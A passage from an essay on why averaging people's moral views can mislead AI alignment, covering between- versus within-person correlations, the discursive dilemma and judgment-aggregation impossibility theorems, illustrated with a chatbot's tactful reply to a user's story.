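The problem also arises when all the data come from one group of people. Psychologists often report that participants judged one action to be worse than another, when they have shown only that the average ratings differed. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) reexamined the data behind ten such publications, five of them on moral judgment, and counted the participants whose own answers fitted the whole reported pattern. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, and was mostly between 20% and 40%.

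In one of the publications, which was their own, participants on average thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. But when the person had to choose which of the two to help, participants on average thought worse of someone who chose the stranger. In two experiments with 203 participants each, only 31% and 29% of participants showed both halves of this pattern. It was still the most common pattern, as the next most common fitted only about 13%. The average pattern would therefore be the best guess about how a new participant would answer, but it would probably be wrong.

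McManus and colleagues went looking for examples of the problem, so we can't tell from their figures how common it is. The 3% came from a claim about four situations. Participants counted as matching the claim only if they rated all four in exactly the right order, and the original averages didn't fully support the claim either. A pattern with many parts is hard to match for the same reason that almost no airman was average on all ten measurements.

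But readers seem to misunderstand such claims. McManus and colleagues showed 588 members of the public and 244 researchers a typical report of results and asked what share of participants its authors meant by "people". Depending on the type of result, 81 to 88% of the public and 73 to 80% of the researchers thought it meant a majority.

Experiments in which each person sees only one version of a question can't show how many individuals follow a pattern. In a 1999 study that McManus and colleagues describe, Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was. Those who saw 9 rated it larger, on average, than other people rated 221, presumably because they compared 9 with small numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Nobody who saw both would have said that 9 was larger. Sauter and Schirmer's composite respondent has the same weakness.

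### From differences between people to changes within one person

Even complete data on individuals may not show how one person's views are related. A one-time survey can show that people who score high on loyalty tend to score low on fairness, but not what happens to someone's view of fairness when they come to care more about loyalty.

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses a simple typing example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. Advice to "type faster to make fewer mistakes" would confuse the pattern across typists with the pattern within each typist.

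Variation between people matches variation within a person when the underlying process is ergodic. An ergodic process must be the same for everyone, and its average, its spread and the relations between its parts must stay constant over time. If both conditions hold, a correlation calculated from many people at one moment will, in the long run, equal the correlation calculated from one person at many moments. Typing meets neither condition, because people differ in skill and improve with practice.

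Fisher and colleagues checked how closely the two kinds of correlation agree in six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands, with between 63 and 535 people in each. Five of the datasets tracked moods and symptoms, and one tracked heart rhythm. We can picture a mood dataset as a table with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. The correlation within a column shows how one person's worry and low mood move together over time. The correlation within a row shows whether the people who worry most on that occasion also have the lowest mood. The researchers calculated a correlation for every column and every row, using similar numbers of columns and rows where the data allowed.

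The average within-person correlation was close to the average between-person correlation in four of the nine comparisons and clearly different in the other five. For low mood and worry, the average correlation was 0.71 between people but only 0.40 within them. Individual correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so worry and low mood rose and fell together closely in some people and were almost unrelated in others.

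Across the nine comparisons, the within-person correlations were two to four times as spread out as the between-person ones. This ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because every row of the table contained the same people, so the between-person correlation had little reason to change much from row to row. The spread among individuals is more important, because it shows that people really did differ in how low mood and worry were linked. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would give a spread of roughly 0.07 in that correlation, but the actual spread was 0.22. It barely changed when the researchers removed the carry-over from one rating to the next.

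*Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a 2019 reply by Adolf and Fried, argued that the standard was too strict. Ergodicity guarantees that a finding about a group applies to its members, but a finding can apply without it. For example, if typists differ only in skill, comparing typists of equal skill may give a result that holds for each of them. Random assignment also helps because it balances out the differences between people, and so can reveal the average effect of a change on a person. Adolf and Fried therefore treat ergodicity as a matter of degree. Their reply weakens the claim that group results never transfer to individuals, but researchers still have to find out which differences matter.

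The way questionnaire answers group together can also differ between a population and an individual. Personality tests commonly sort people's answers into five broad traits, known as the Big Five. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) describes work by Peter Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell, who analysed many repeated answers from single individuals. They found two, three or four underlying factors depending on the person, and the same question could group with different questions in different people. Moral foundations also come from patterns of difference between people, so each person's moral thinking may not have five or six parts that correspond to them.

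### Political beliefs over time

The closest evidence to moral views comes from research on political beliefs. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, used surveys that asked the same people the same questions repeatedly, over periods from six months to ten years. Of the Dutch and American samples, only the Dutch one was representative of its population. Correlations between political beliefs were larger across people than within individuals, and in some cases the two had opposite signs.

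They also found that most of the variation in answers came from stable differences between people, which is why a one-off survey is a poor guide to change within a person. The earlier equation applies again, with people in place of countries and occasions in place of people. Suppose that stable differences make up 80% of the variance in each of two beliefs, and that the beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 between people and −0.2 within them. A single survey would then show a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.2) = 0.36$. This result would almost entirely reflect differences between people, with no sign of the negative correlation within them.

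In *How we connect our political beliefs*, an interview with Brandt, Grossmann (2022) notes that Americans who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty. This may be because parties and social groups bundle the two positions. If so, someone who changed their mind about abortion might have no reason to reconsider the death penalty.

However, two beliefs may be connected in a person's mind even if their correlation within individuals is weak. If someone's real views hardly change, most of the variation in their answers will be noise, such as careless responses or different readings of the question, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Noise alone would not turn a strong positive correlation negative, so a reversal is stronger evidence than a weak correlation that the group pattern does not hold within individuals. The exception is a reversed correlation so close to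 zero that chance could explain it.

Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) show in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* how hard it is to distinguish real change from this noise. They write the average change in a belief as the product of three quantities: the share of people who changed, how far they moved, and the balance between upward and downward moves. An average rise of 0.2 points could mean that 20% of people moved up by a full point, that 40% moved up by half a point, or that 40% moved by a full point, three-quarters of them up and one-quarter down.

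A group average can change because many people shift slightly or because a few switch completely. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps distinguish between these possibilities, but often isn't enough to establish which occurred. American support for legalising marijuana rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. Keskintürk and colleagues found that the answers of people interviewed several times in those years were compatible with both explanations. Simulations could identify the individuals who had really changed, but only under very narrow conditions.

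### What follows for AI

The ecological fallacy matters when an AI system relies on how values are related. A model that has learned only that Country B averages 5 on loyalty and 5 on fairness avoids the fallacy, because it has learned nothing about how the two are related. But developers usually want a model to generalise. They may want it to guess how a user who stresses loyalty thinks about fairness, or to answer a survey as different people would. A model that learned from the means of Countries A, B and C would infer that the two values rise together. It would then predict that the users who value loyalty most also care most about fairness, when within each country those people care least.

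Comparing averages wouldn't expose the mistake. Suppose the model simulated Country A as three people, one scoring 1 on both values, one scoring 4 on both and one scoring 7 on both. Each question would have the right mean and spread of answers, but the relationship between the two values would be reversed. Comparing whole combinations of answers is a more demanding test. Real language models also learn from text in which individuals express several views at once, so they aren't confined to averages. How much this protects them from the mistake has to be tested, and may vary between pairs of values.

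The right data depend on what the system has to do. To predict a person's remaining answers from a few known ones, it needs the combined answers of many individuals, which a single good survey can provide. Predicting how someone's other views would shift after they change their mind on one issue is harder. If a chatbot told a new supporter of abortion rights that they could now be expected to oppose the death penalty, it would be treating a difference between people as evidence of how one person's views change.

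A proper test would recruit people in several countries and ask each person the same large set of moral questions on several occasions. The 36 items of the MFQ-2 form 630 pairs. For each pair, researchers could calculate the correlation between country means, between people in the same country, and within people over time. They could then give a model some of a person's answers and ask it to predict the others, or tell it how one answer changed between two occasions and ask what else changed. If the model learned how answers are related from group averages, it should do worst on the pairs for which these three correlations differ in sign.

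Such a study would be difficult to run. With ten rounds of questions, one person's correlation between two unrelated answers would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.33, which is too much to distinguish most people from one another. Fisher and colleagues could collect dozens of ratings in a month because moods change by the hour. Views about authority may hardly change in a year, so asking about them three times a day would mostly record noise. Researchers could pool the within-person data for a steadier estimate, but *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* warns that pooled results represent individuals poorly unless they are alike.

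Researchers could also ask several questions about each value, and repeat some of them after a short interval, to learn how much of the apparent change is noise. They could give a randomly chosen half of the participants an argument about one issue, then see whether their views on related issues change too. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* reports four studies, with between 387 and 1,156 participants, that used a similarity task to measure each person's belief system directly. This method avoids years of waiting, but people's sense of how their beliefs fit together may not match how those beliefs change.

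## When consistent people produce an inconsistent majority

The last section described statistical links between answers, where people who give one answer tend to give another. Moral questions can also be linked by logic, so that anyone who accepts two statements has to accept a third. If we take the majority answer to each question separately, we can end up accepting the first two statements and rejecting the third, even when every person in the population is consistent.

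Suppose a user shows a chatbot a short story and asks whether it is good. The chatbot praises the dialogue and doesn't mention the weak plot. Three equally large groups of people judge the reply. They all agree that only deception could make the reply wrong, so statement (c) below is true exactly when (a) and (b) are both true.

| | (a) This reply deceives the user | (b) Deceiving a user is wrong even when it helps | (c) This reply is wrong |
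|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Group 2 | yes | no | no |
| Group 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Group 2 thinks the reply is a white lie and that white lies are fine. Group 3 is strict about deception but thinks the reply is merely tactful. Each group's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, which is called a discursive dilemma. Two-thirds of people say the reply deceives the user, two-thirds say deceiving a user is wrong even when it helps, and two-thirds say the reply isn't wrong, but nobody holds all three views.

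An inconsistent majority requires at least three linked questions. Any two majorities share at least one person, so two answers that contradict each other can't both win, but three majorities may have no member common to all of them. In this example, groups 1 and 2 form the majority for (a), groups 1 and 3 form the majority for (b), and groups 2 and 3 form the majority against (c).

A majority can be inconsistent even when people disagree about how the questions are linked. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who vote on whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. The first expert says yes to all three. The second expects the gases to pass that level but denies that the ice would then disappear. The third accepts the link but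 doesn't expect the gases to rise that far. The majority therefore accepts that the gases will pass the level and that the ocean will be ice-free if they do, but rejects the conclusion that it will be ice-free.

### From courts to any group that gives reasons

The modern discussion began with two American legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied courts with several judges. In their best-known example, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge says yes to both, the second says yes only to the contract, and the third says yes only to the breach. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the verdict, but must pay if they vote on each issue separately, because each issue gets two yes votes out of three.

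Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, points out that this "doctrinal paradox" first appears in a 1992 article by Kornhauser, not in the 1986 article that many authors cite. It becomes central in a joint article a year later. Mongin also suggests that the more interesting version concerns a later judge, who has to make sense of three rulings that earlier judges reached separately. An AI system trained on many people's separate judgments is in much the same position.

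The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that any group that gives reasons for its decisions can face the problem, and he renamed it the discursive dilemma. The problem can also build up over a series of votes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must vote on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on the answer.

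Most writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin distinguishes them. Kornhauser and Sager's doctrinal paradox is that two ways of counting a court's votes can give different verdicts. List and Pettit's discursive dilemma is that the majority's answers, taken together, can contradict one another, whether or not anyone has labelled some statements as reasons and others as verdicts. The discursive dilemma suits moral surveys better because survey designers rarely specify which answers are supposed to support which others.

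The problem is much older than either name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions versions by the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca in 1921. The Marquis de Condorcet had already shown in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each voter ranks the three options consistently. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) rewrites Condorcet's case as three yes-or-no questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is A better than C? The resulting table has the same pattern of answers as the one about the chatbot.

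### Two repairs

A group can restore consistency by voting only on the premises, here (a) and (b), and accepting whatever follows. With this premise-based procedure, the group judges the chatbot's reply wrong. It can instead use a conclusion-based procedure, voting only on the conclusion, (c), and ignoring the majorities on (a) and (b). It then judges the reply acceptable.

Premise-based voting gives the group a verdict and reasons for it, but two-thirds of the members reject that verdict. Conclusion-based voting adopts the verdict those members favor but leaves the group without reasons for it. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that this procedure always leaves the group's view incomplete. A chatbot built this way would classify this reply as acceptable without determining whether that is because the reply isn't deceptive or because helpful deception is fine.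 Those two reasons would lead to opposite answers in other cases.

Premise-based voting also requires people to agree on which statements are the premises. As List and Pettit put it, "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". Someone may be more confident that the chatbot's kind reply was acceptable than they are in any general rule about deception, and so give up the rule. A group could do the same by keeping the majority answers to (a) and (c) and rejecting (b). Philosophers routinely revise principles in light of cases, and vice versa, so it isn't obvious that votes on principles should take priority.

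If the questions have true answers, the procedures can also be compared by how likely each is to get the conclusion right. List (2002) makes this comparison in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, building on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose that both premises are true, and that each person judges them independently, with a 60% chance of being right about each. Only 36% of people will then accept both. In a large group, conclusion-based voting will almost certainly reject the true conclusion, while premise-based voting will almost certainly accept it.

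If at least one premise is false, conclusion-based voting is at least as likely as premise-based voting to reach the correct verdict, though sometimes for the wrong reasons. Premise-based voting is always at least as likely to reach it for the right reasons. This argument is more convincing for (a), which is largely about what the reply would lead a user to believe, than for (b), where people may disagree about values without anyone having made a mistake.

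### A verdict that nobody shares

List and Pettit describe a case in which premise-based voting is harder to defend. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
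|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, so premise-based voting takes away a pay rise that all three employees want to keep.

This result has some merit. Each employee has been outvoted on only one point, and being outvoted is a normal part of deciding together. If employee 1 accepted her colleagues' view that the measure would work, her own answers to the other questions would commit her to giving up the money. The group could also state its reasons openly and apply them again in the next case.

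But two votes to one is weak evidence. Suppose each premise had a 50% chance of being true before the vote, and each employee independently has a 70% chance of being right about each one. One yes vote cancels the no vote, and the remaining yes vote makes each premise 70% likely to be true. The chance that all three are true is only $0.7^3$, or about 34%. So the employees would be right to doubt the conclusion even if they trusted one another's judgment on every premise.

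A larger group may not remove this difficulty. If 300 employees split in the same proportions, each premise would win by 100 votes, and under the same assumptions it would almost certainly be true. But if people had answered each question separately, about 30% of them would have accepted all three premises. If none did, something must have linked their answers. Perhaps most of them had decided to keep the money and then looked for one premise to reject. They could accept the other two and still keep the money, so those majorities would be a poor basis for overruling everyone.

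What the premises are about also matters. An employee who can't afford to lose the money hasn't made an error that her colleagues' votes could correct. The same is true of many moral premises. Suppose people agree that an AI assistant should refuse a request only if the user probably means harm, refusing would make a difference, and the possible harm outweighs the value of an answer. If a different third of the public thinks each condition is unmet, then each person thinks one condition is unmet and wants the assistant to answer. Premise-based voting would still make it refuse, because two-thirds of people think each condition is met.

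If the members of a group have agreed to be bound by votes on the reasons for a verdict, those votes can justify a verdict that no member holds, even when a different majority supports each reason. The employees might have made such an agreement. People who answer a moral questionnaire usually haven't, and they might be surprised to learn that their answers about principles had been used to overrule their unanimous view of a case.

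### What an AI system would inherit

Suppose a developer surveys the public about both principles and cases, and trains a model to give the majority answer to every question. In the short story example, the model would learn to say that the reply deceives the user, that such deception is wrong, and that the reply is fine. These answers are inconsistent, and no respondent gave all three. In a new case involving a white lie, the model might apply the principle or copy the verdict on the story, and the survey results don't settle which it should do.

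A benchmark that scores each answer separately would reward the contradictory model for matching the majority on all three questions, since any consistent model can match the majority on at most two. To find the contradiction, the developer has to know how the questions are linked and check the answers together.

Current training methods create some of the conditions for an inconsistent majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects reduce people's conflicting preferences between two responses to a single majority label. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes Anthropic's Collective Constitution, in which participants chose principles for a model by majority vote, although substantial minorities disagreed. The model then had to interpret those principles itself.

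Training on principles alone is similar to premise-based voting, except that the public votes only on (b) and the model decides whether a particular reply is deceptive. Training only on people's verdicts about particular replies is closer to conclusion-based voting. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* recommends adding cases to the principles so that people can say what the principles mean in practice. This would give a model clearer guidance, but the principles and cases could contradict each other if separate majorities decided them.

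Developers could run into the same problem without surveying anyone. Dietrich and List note that it can also arise when someone combines the judgments of several AI agents.

### People are inconsistent too

One could object that real people often contradict themselves, so an AI system with a few contradictions would be no worse. *Justice After Identity* warns that human preferences may be internally inconsistent and may depend on how a question is framed. List and Pettit also concede that their model requires more orderly judgments than most people have.

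Taking the majority answer to each question separately can produce an inconsistent set of answers even when every respondent is consistent. Correcting respondents' mistakes or discarding careless respondents therefore does not guarantee a consistent result. List adds that his model makes contradictions less likely by leaving out inconsistent people.

A person who notices that two of their beliefs conflict can ask which they have better reason to keep. In the chatbot example, no individual's beliefs conflict, so someone has to choose which majority to overrule, and in doing so decide whose views should count.

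The objection has more force if many respondents hold the contradictory combination themselves. Suppose a third of people answer yes-yes-yes, a third yes-yes-no and a third no-no-no. The totals for each question are the same as in the original table, but a third of people actually hold the majority's inconsistent position, and they may have overlooked the link between the questions. To distinguish this case from a true discursive dilemma, a developer needs each person's full set of answers. The developer could then show the people who answered yes-yes-no their own answers and ask them to reconsider, but this wouldn't help with the population in the original table, where everyone is already consistent.

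### How often it happens

List worked out the exact conditions for a contradiction. Let $x$ be the share of people who accept (a), $y$ the share who accept (b), and $z$ the share who accept both. If everyone is consistent, the majority contradicts itself exactly when

$$x > \tfrac12, \qquad y > \tfrac12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad z < \tfrac12.$$

He then calculated how likely this is if each person independently has a fixed chance of holding each of the four consistent combinations. The table gives some of his results, with the combinations listed in the order (a), (b), (c).

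| Yes-yes-yes | Yes-no-no | No-yes-no | No-no-no | 3 people | 31 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 29% | 54% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 52% | 74% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 44% | 26% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 91% | almost 100% |

The often-quoted figure of 25% applies only to large groups in which all four combinations are equally common. In every other row, the probability approaches either 0 or 100% as the group grows, and a shift of one or two percentage points can decide which. In a survey of many thousands of people, the result therefore depends much more on how opinions are distributed than on luck.

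The condition also rules out a contradiction when three-quarters of people accept each premise, because at least $x + y - 1$ of the population must accept both. If 60% accept each and the two answers are unrelated, only 36% accept both and the majority contradicts itself. Preventing this would take a correlation of more than about 0.58 between the answers, meaning that people who thought the reply deceptive would also have to be much stricter about deception. Extra premises make a contradiction harder to avoid. If a conclusion depends on five unrelated premises with equal support, each needs the support of about 87% of people for a majority to accept all five.

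List's model assumes that everyone has the same chances of holding each view. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let people's tendencies differ and be related in any way, requiring only that the remaining random variation be independent from person to person. They again found that contradictions become vanishingly rare in large groups under some conditions and remain common under others.

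These models don't show which conditions hold for moral opinions. Liu and Xia note that a lack of data has limited empirical work, partly because many classic examples come from rare and confidential decisions such as court cases. List's real-world evidence is indirect. He points to the three environmental measures on the 1990 California ballot, where few voters had chosen the combination that won. If voters had also been asked whether to adopt that combination as a package, they would presumably have rejected it, and the four results would have been inconsistent.

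A fairly inexpensive moral survey could provide better evidence. Researchers would ask the same people whether they accept a principle, whether a case falls under it, and whether the action in that case was wrong. They would then count how often the majority answers contradict each other and how many individuals give contradictory answers.

### Which repair people prefer

If neither repair is clearly right, developers might ask the public to choose. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, showed 1,092 people how seven administrators voted on whether an employee met the two requirements for a new post, being young and being trilingual. Four thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. In another version, the post required management experience instead of three languages.

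Depending on the version, between 35% and 52% of participants preferred premise-based voting, which means voting on each criterion separately. Participants generally found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. Support for voting on the criteria was higher when the post was sought-after than when nobody wanted it, so participants leaned towards whichever procedure was better for the employee.

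Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch verdicts when the labels changed. He gave 260 people a similar table and asked if an employee was "competent and motivated". Later he gave them the same pattern of votes with the labels changed to "incompetent" and "unmotivated". The share who reached the premise-based verdict fell from 61% to 45%. In a second experiment, 244 people judged whether an employee was "competent or motivated", and the share who reached the conclusion-based verdict fell from 57% to 44% when the labels became negative. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order could have contributed, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

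*The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (2011) suggests that people choose the procedure that best avoids the mistake they worry about most, such as wrongly calling someone incompetent. That would be a sensible strategy, but in pilot work many participants couldn't apply premise-based voting correctly when asked to.

The same review describes more favourable evidence for premise-based voting. Juries that settled the facts before discussing a verdict seemed to work more carefully and were more satisfied. In an experiment with mock juries, even members who disagreed with the final decision found it more satisfying when the group had settled the facts first. But those jurors had discussed the case together, which survey respondents don't do.

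Bonnefon warns that whoever chooses the procedure can choose the outcome. His experiments suggest that letting the public choose the procedure wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the wording of the question also affects their choice. People might favour one procedure when asked whether the chatbot's reply was wrong, and the other when asked whether it was acceptable.

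## What the impossibility theorems prove and how to escape them

Premise-based and conclusion-based voting each remove a contradiction by ignoring some of the votes. A voting rule that never produced a contradiction in the first place would be better, but in 2002 List and Pettit proved that no such rule can meet four conditions that many people would expect of a fair vote.

- It works for any combination of individual answers, provided that each person answers every question and is consistent.
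- It treats people equally, so the result stays the same if two people swap their answers.
- It treats statements equally. The group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and two statements with the same supporters get the same verdict.
- Its results are complete and consistent. The group accepts every statement or its opposite, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

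Majority voting meets the first three conditions. So do rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity, and even a rule that always sides with the minority.

### The proof

Suppose we ask an odd number of people, $n$, about two unrelated statements, p and q, and about "p and q", and they answer as follows.

| Number of people | p | q | p and q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
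| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| $(n-1)/2$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $(n-3)/2$ | no | no | no | yes |
| **Supporters** | $(n+1)/2$ | $(n+1)/2$ | $(n-1)/2$ | $(n+1)/2$ |

Since the rule treats people equally, only the number of supporters can matter. Since it treats statements equally, the same number must always have the same effect. The group must therefore accept all three of p, q and "not both", or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, it must accept "p and q", because it has to accept either "not both" or its opposite. But "p and q" implies p, which the group has rejected.

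If the number of people is even, suppose that half accept both p and q and the other half accept neither. The statements "p and q" and "not both p and q" then have equal support. The group must either accept both statements, which is a contradiction, or reject both, which leaves the question unanswered. The problem also arises when the number is odd, so it doesn't depend on ties.

With 101 people, 50 accept both statements, 49 accept neither and two accept just one. Every rule of this kind can therefore fail for the same population, even if nearly everyone in it belongs to one of two coherent camps. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the number of votes needed for acceptance won't avoid the problem.

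For the same three statements, allowing a rule to fail extremely rarely adds nothing useful. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) examined rules that could be inconsistent, or fail to decide each question separately, for a small share of the possible combinations of answers. Any rule that failed rarely enough either almost always rejected p or q, or nearly matched a rule that accepts a statement only when every member of some fixed group does.

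This result is weaker for large groups, because the permitted share of lapses shrinks with the square of the number of people. For a survey of thousands, it excludes only rules that almost never lapse. Nehama also assumed that people answer independently and that every consistent set of answers is equally likely, which isn't true of real moral opinions.

### Dropping equal treatment

A developer could give some people, such as experts, more votes than others, but this doesn't help much. The reason is a result that *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) calls the "canonical theorem". The theorem doesn't require people to be treated equally, only that there be no dictator, meaning one person whose answers always become the group's answers. It also allows different rules for different questions, such as a simple majority for one and two-thirds for another. Each result must still depend only on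 people's answers to that question, a condition called independence, and the group must accept anything that everyone accepts. For many sets of linked questions, only a dictatorship can meet these two conditions and always give complete and consistent results.

A simpler version of the theorem shows how the dictator arises. It uses one rule for all statements and assumes that extra support never hurts a statement. The argument follows *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009). A set of people is decisive if the group accepts a statement whenever everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Suppose A and B are two decisive sets, and there are three statements that can't all be true, although any two can.

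Suppose that people in both sets accept only statements 1 and 2, the other members of A accept only 1 and 3, and everyone else accepts only 2 and 3. Then everyone in A accepts statement 1, and everyone in B accepts statement 2. The group therefore accepts both, so it must reject statement 3. Only the people in both sets reject statement 3, so the overlap between A and B is decisive too.

If one member of a decisive set of two or more people disagrees with everyone else in the group about a statement, the group has to side with one or the other, so either that person is decisive alone or everyone else is decisive together. In the second case, the original set without that person is also decisive, because it is the overlap of two decisive sets. Repeating this step eventually leaves one person who decides everything.

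### Which questions cause trouble

Majority voting always gives consistent results unless the statements being voted on include three or more that are inconsistent together but would be consistent if any one of them were dropped. In that case, majority voting fails for some populations, and so does every other non-dictatorial rule that treats all statements alike and never rejects a statement because more people support it.

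When each question can have its own rule, dictatorship is unavoidable only if the questions are more densely linked. A chain of implications must lead from every statement to every other, using other statements on the list as background assumptions where necessary. The questions about the chatbot's reply to the short story fail this test, provided that everyone agrees on how they are linked, because a yes to one question can lead to a no on another, but no chain leads from a no to a yes. For example, a person who accepts that the reply deceives the user but denies that it is wrong must reject the principle against helpful deception.

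The group can therefore treat people equally and never contradict itself on these questions by answering yes only if everyone says yes. If everyone accepts both premises, everyone also accepts the conclusion. Otherwise, the group rejects the conclusion and at least one premise. But this rule is unattractive, because a single person among a million could stop the group from calling a reply deceptive.

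Mongin shows that even this escape fails if people also vote on the rule that links the questions. Suppose the rule is that a reply is wrong exactly when it deceives the user and such deception is wrong. Someone who rejects this rule and also denies that the reply is wrong must logically accept both premises. If either premise were false, the rule would imply that the reply isn't wrong, and this person could not consistently reject it. This step treats the rule as a claim about one reply. In ordinary moral argument, someone can reject a general rule while agreeing with what it implies in a particular case, so real principles may be less tightly linked to judgments about cases than the theorem requires.

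Another version of the theorem concerns premise-based voting, which in the last section took away a pay rise that all three employees wanted to keep. A group could try to prevent such results by voting separately on each premise but requiring that any conclusion all members share be kept. If the premises are closely enough linked, only a dictatorship over the premises can always meet both conditions.

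Asking about what must or may be true may not help either. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, proved a similar theorem for statements made from a single claim by repeatedly adding "necessarily", or by alternating "necessarily" and "possibly". Moral surveys would not ask about statements such as "lying is necessarily, necessarily, necessarily wrong". The theorem shows that links between hedged judgments can force a dictatorship, but it does not show that this happens with the hedges people ordinarily use.

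### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's cycle, mentioned in the last section, has the same structure. Any two of its three majority preferences are consistent, but all three together aren't. Suppose three equal groups rank three replies to the user with the short story: blunt, tactful and evasive. From best to worst, the first group ranks them blunt, tactful, evasive; the second ranks them tactful, evasive, blunt; and the third ranks them evasive, blunt, tactful. Two-thirds of people then prefer blunt to tactful, two-thirds prefer tactful to evasive, and two-thirds prefer evasive to blunt.

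The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, it must be a dictatorship.

One can derive a version of Arrow's theorem from the canonical theorem by rewriting rankings as yes-or-no answers, as Grandi did with Condorcet's cycle. Arrow's condition about pairs then becomes independence, and the links between the answers are dense enough for the canonical theorem to apply. Mongin cautions that this derivation covers only rankings without ties, and that Arrow's full theorem needs a more roundabout proof.

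### Accepting only large majorities

Every escape from the theorems gives up at least one of their conditions. To compare the escapes, suppose that 100 people judge the chatbot's reply and agree, as before, on how the three questions are linked.

| Number of people | (a) This reply deceives the user | (b) Deceiving a user is wrong even when it helps | (c) This reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | yes |
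| 32 | yes | no | no |
| 18 | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes (72)** | **yes (58)** | **no (60)** |

One option is to accept an answer only if more than two-thirds of people give it, and to leave the other questions open. In this survey, the group would accept (a) and take no position on (b) or (c).

This can't produce a contradiction here. If three answers each had more than two-thirds support, fewer than a third of people would reject each one. At least one person would then accept all three, and that person would be inconsistent. More generally, if the largest set of statements that clash only when taken together has $k$ members, List explains that the threshold must be above

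$$\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

The pay-rise case has three premises and a conclusion, so it needs a majority of more than three-quarters. A verdict that depended on ten conditions would need about 91%.

The drawback is that many questions stay open, often the ones people wanted answered. The chatbot must still either send the reply or not, so someone other than the public has to decide. The group may also fail to draw an obvious conclusion. If 40 people answered yes-yes-yes, 30 yes-no-no and 30 no-yes-no, then (a) and (b) would each pass with 70% support. But (c), which follows from them, would stay open because neither the 40% who accept it nor the 60% who reject it are a large enough majority.

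The group could add such conclusions afterwards, but it would then be judging the reply wrong with only 40% support. If it wants a question-by-question rule that always accepts the conclusions that follow from its judgments, the related theorems rule out everything except rules that require a fixed set of people to all agree before the group accepts anything. When that set is the whole population, the rule is unanimity, which would settle very few questions. Large majorities are therefore better for identifying a few widely shared commitments than for guiding a chatbot through every case.

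### Deciding questions in a fixed order

A group can also decide the questions one at a time, taking a majority vote unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer. The results are always consistent, but they depend on the order of the questions.

| First two questions | Majority answers | Forced answer to the remaining question | Share of people who reject the forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
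| (a) and (b) | yes, yes | (c) yes | 60% |
| (a) and (c) | yes, no | (b) no | 58% |
| (b) and (c) | yes, no | (a) no | 72% |

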